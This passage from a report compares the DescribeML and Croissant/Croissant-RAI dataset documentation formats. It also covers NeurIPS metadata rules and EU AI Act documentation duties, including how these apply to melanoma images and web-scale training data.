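Giner-Miguelez and colleagues recommended two structured formats to journals, DescribeML and Croissant. Croissant, which the consortium MLCommons maintains, has spread much further. The data platforms Harvard Dataverse, Kaggle, Hugging Face and OpenML generate Croissant files automatically.

A Croissant file lists a dataset's name, licence, creators and the location of each data file, and describes the records and columns in those files. For the melanoma images, it could specify which column holds the diagnosis and how to match each row to a photograph. A developer can then use a few lines of code to load the data into PyTorch, TensorFlow or JAX, which are common tools for training models. Search engines can also read Croissant files.

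The core format has little room for how people labelled the data or whom it might harm. MLCommons' *Croissant RAI Specification* (2024) adds 20 fields for this ("RAI" stands for responsible AI). In *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI*, Jain, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) explain the five uses that guided the choice of fields:

- **Data life cycle:** why and how the creators made the dataset, and how they will maintain it
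- **Data labelling:** who labelled the data, on what platform, and with how many labels per item
- **Participatory data:** how a large, loosely organised group built a dataset, as some 23,000 editors did with Wikidata
- **Safety and fairness:** known biases, limits and sensitive information
- **Regulatory compliance:** what legal teams need to know about privacy, maintenance and intended use.

### How much of this came from DescribeML?

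Giner Miguelez writes in the thesis summary that DescribeML "served as a basis" for Croissant-RAI. The published evidence supports a weaker claim. Jain and colleagues list DescribeML as one of eight frameworks they started from, along with Hugging Face's dataset cards, Kaggle's metadata and the Dataset Nutrition Label. In its examples of where fields came from, MLCommons traces social impact, biases and limitations to Hugging Face, and data collection to Kaggle. DescribeML covers these subjects too, but the overlap is weak evidence of influence because the datasheets that inspired both DescribeML and the Hugging Face cards also cover them.

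The clearest link between DescribeML and Croissant-RAI is Giner-Miguelez, who is one of seven core contributors among the Croissant-RAI paper's 18 authors and also co-wrote the main Croissant paper of 2024. Gómez and Cabot did not co-write either paper. Croissant-RAI's description of its limitations field also includes "generalization limits", the term all three used in their survey of data papers. DescribeML was probably one of several influences on Croissant-RAI.

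None of this shows that anyone outside the team documents datasets in DescribeML. Jain and colleagues took ideas from it but wrote all their examples in Croissant. The few stars on DescribeML's GitHub page don't suggest wide use either.

### What Croissant-RAI left out

Nineteen of the 20 fields in Croissant-RAI 1.0 hold text, and the other holds dates. The table compares some of DescribeML's entries with the nearest of these fields.

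| DescribeML | Croissant-RAI 1.0 | What was lost |
|---|---|---|
| Social issue, with a type and related attributes | Separate fields for biases, social impact and sensitive information | The link to a column |
| Labelling process, with its team and requirements | Annotation protocol, platform and annotator demographics | The link to the labels it produced |
| Gathering process, with its sources and their noise | Data collection, raw data and timeframe | Separate entries for each process |
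| Discouraged uses | Part of the limitations field | A place of their own |
| Statistics and consistency rules for each attribute | No field | Both, unless the core file includes them |

The DescribeML description of the melanoma dataset links its skin-colour bias to the collection process at Melanoma Institute Australia. Croissant-RAI allows only one entry for data collection, so the dataset's creators would have to describe every hospital in that entry. They could still mention the bias and the hospital, but a program could not follow a link from one to the other.

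This partly brings back the problem DescribeML was meant to solve. A program can find every dataset with an entry under "biases", but it can't easily sort datasets by the annotators' experience if each creator describes it in different words. Language models make this less of a problem than it was in 2022. The simpler format also lets creators paste in paragraphs they have already written. DescribeML's links are optional, so many of its users might have left them out anyway.

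### What Croissant 1.1 added

MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026), published in January as version 1.1, restores some of the links. It recommends PROV-O, a provenance vocabulary from the web standards body W3C. Creators can attach provenance to a whole dataset, a file, a column or a single value. If several doctors label a set of photographs, the Croissant file can link each label to the doctor who chose it and record that doctor's age and gender. This is more precise than DescribeML, which describes the labelling team as a whole. The new provisions don't cover biases, so they don't restore the link from a bias to a column.

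Version 1.1 also lets creators express conditions of use as codes. For example, a hospital can permit only non-commercial research on Alzheimer's disease, and a program can then exclude its data from a commercial project. This could help with licences, which language models still struggle to extract from papers.

But codes can be wrong too. The text above one of the specification's examples describes a policy that allows general research, but the code in the example permits "Health or Medical or Biomedical Use". A person might notice the difference, but a program that reads only the code would apply the wrong policy.

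### What NeurIPS now requires

NeurIPS made Croissant files mandatory for its datasets track in 2025. The following year, the track's chairs announced that the files must also include responsible-AI fields, in *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026*, by Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues (2026). The chairs chose the fields with the Croissant-RAI team, and Joaquin Vanschoren is also an author of the Croissant-RAI paper.

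NeurIPS requires eight fields: limitations, biases, sensitive information, use cases, social impact, whether the dataset contains synthetic data, which datasets it comes from, and how people collected, processed and labelled it. Reviewers check for them, and a missing answer can be grounds for rejection. The four hosting platforms fill in only the core fields, so authors have to add the rest by hand or in an online editor.

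This is close to what Giner-Miguelez and colleagues asked journals to do. It also allows a before-and-after test of their theory that authors document what the rules call for.

The eight fields do not include maintenance plans or annotator demographics. Authors should describe the people who labelled the data in the same field that covers collection, cleaning and quality checks. Few NeurIPS papers in the earlier survey described the annotators, so a separate field might have been more useful.

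Al Attrach, Fani and colleagues, including Giner-Miguelez, point out that making a Croissant file generally starts with uploading the data to a public platform, which is infeasible for large local repositories and those with restricted access. DescribeML avoids this problem because its preloader reads a file from within the code editor. Croissant users now have a similar option in Croissant Baker, an early-stage tool that analyses a local folder.

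### What the AI Act requires, and when

The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its provisions take effect in stages. Article 10 covers the data used to develop "high-risk" systems, such as those for remote biometric identification. Companies must manage how they collect, label and clean the data, check it for biases that could harm people, and act against any they find. The data must be "sufficiently representative" for the system's purpose and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors.

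Annex IV lists the technical documentation required for the same systems. Where relevant, this includes "datasheets" that describe the training data's provenance and main characteristics, and how people selected, labelled and cleaned the data. The annex doesn't require Gebru and colleagues' questions or any particular format.

Neither duty applies yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed both through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that have their own EU safety laws. The 2028 date would probably apply to a melanoma detector that needs outside approval as a medical device. Systems on the market by the relevant date are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly.

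One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, a timeline updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They have since published one standard, on quality management, and are still working on the others, so companies have no official standard yet for meeting Article 10.

### How the legal demands fit DescribeML

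The table shows where a company could record the information that Article 10 and Annex IV require. "None" means that DescribeML has no dedicated entry for it, although a creator could mention it in a free-text description.

| Legal demand | Place in DescribeML |
|---|---|
| How people collected the data, and its origin | Gathering processes and sources |
| The original purpose of collecting personal data | None |
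| Labelling procedures | Labelling processes |
| Assumptions about what the data measures | None |
| Suitable statistics for the people the system will affect | Attribute statistics and comparisons with outside sources |
| Examination for possible biases | Social issues, for the results only |
| Measures to prevent or reduce biases | None |
| Shortcomings in the data, and how to address them | Quality metrics and social issues, but not the remedy |
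| Training methods | None |

Some of DescribeML's headings match the law less closely than their names suggest. "Purposes" explains why the dataset exists, which may differ from why the data was first collected. For example, a hospital may have taken the photographs to treat patients. "Gaps" means a need that the dataset should fill, whereas Article 10 covers what is missing from the data.

The main mismatch is that DescribeML describes a dataset, whereas Article 10 of the EU AI Act regulates the work of a company building a particular system. The people who published the melanoma images couldn't have listed the measures against bias taken by every company that might use them. A company could start from their description, but it would have to explain how it examined and used the data itself.

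### Can a program check compliance?

Jain and colleagues present regulatory compliance as one use of Croissant-RAI, and say that compliance officers and legal teams need this kind of information to assess a dataset. A program can help them find missing answers, which would save time for a regulator with hundreds of files to check. The NeurIPS validator already checks that a file follows the format, has the required fields, and contains records that load.

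The Digital Omnibus also gives structured descriptions some legal support. National authorities that protect fundamental rights can obtain documentation from market regulators in a "machine-readable format", though this provision doesn't mention fixed fields.

A complete file can still be wrong. One of Jain and colleagues' examples describes ROOTS, a huge collection of text for training language models, but its "biases" entry is about ratings of conversations for hate speech and misinformation. That entry fits another of their examples, a set of chatbot conversations called DICES, so they probably put the text in the wrong record. A program that checked only for empty fields would miss this mistake.

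A language model could probably detect that the entry didn't fit, but it could not determine from the description alone whether anyone had examined ROOTS for bias, or whether the examination was good enough. An inspector would need the test results, and preferably the data, to judge that.

Compliance also depends on how a company uses the data. The melanoma images from Vienna might be representative enough for a clinic with mostly fair-skinned patients but not for a hospital in Abuja. Article 10 allows a company to meet its requirements by combining several datasets, so an accurate description of one dataset isn't enough to determine whether the company complies.

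Recording the melanoma patients' skin types to check for bias may involve sensitive personal data. *Article 4a*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, allows companies to process such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The Omnibus added this article, and it already applies. The article may do more for fairness than another documentation field, since it lets companies look for biases nobody has recorded.

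### Does DescribeML suit web-scale data?

One documentation duty is already in force. Under *Article 53*, providers of general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content. Open-source models are not exempt. The duty took effect on 2 August 2025, and the EU's AI Office has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026, as the law firm Slaughter and May explains. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

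The summary must follow the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, providers have to list the large public datasets they used, describe the private ones, and name the crawlers that gathered web data. The news site PYMNTS reports that they must also list the top 10% of domains by amount of data scraped, or the top 5% for smaller companies.

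DescribeML could record the public and private datasets as sources, but it has no dedicated entry for crawlers or for a ranked list of domains. It is also meant to describe one dataset, while the summary covers all of a model's training data.

ROOTS gives some idea of how well DescribeML would suit such data. It was gathered from many sources to train BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters. According to its Croissant-RAI record, spam makes pornographic text too common, some personal information remains, and the sources over-represent privileged voices. DescribeML's section on social concerns could record all three problems.

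The composition part would be less useful. A table of patients has columns for age and sex, but a scraped page may contain only text and an address, and nobody knows the ages of the millions of people who wrote such pages. Much of the text has no labels, so there is no labelling team to describe. The share of text in each language or from each source would be informative, but DescribeML's preloader starts from a CSV table, so a program would first have to calculate those shares from the raw text. Croissant 1.1 is a better fit because its files can link a dataset to the datasets it came from, each with its own description, and can mark data that keeps changing.

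Even a compulsory template has not ensured good documentation. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* project found 80 public summaries and identified problems with vague and incomplete information. In *Recommendations*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) call the lack of available summaries the most prominent problem. The AI Office is now investigating whether providers have complied, and those that have not could face fines.
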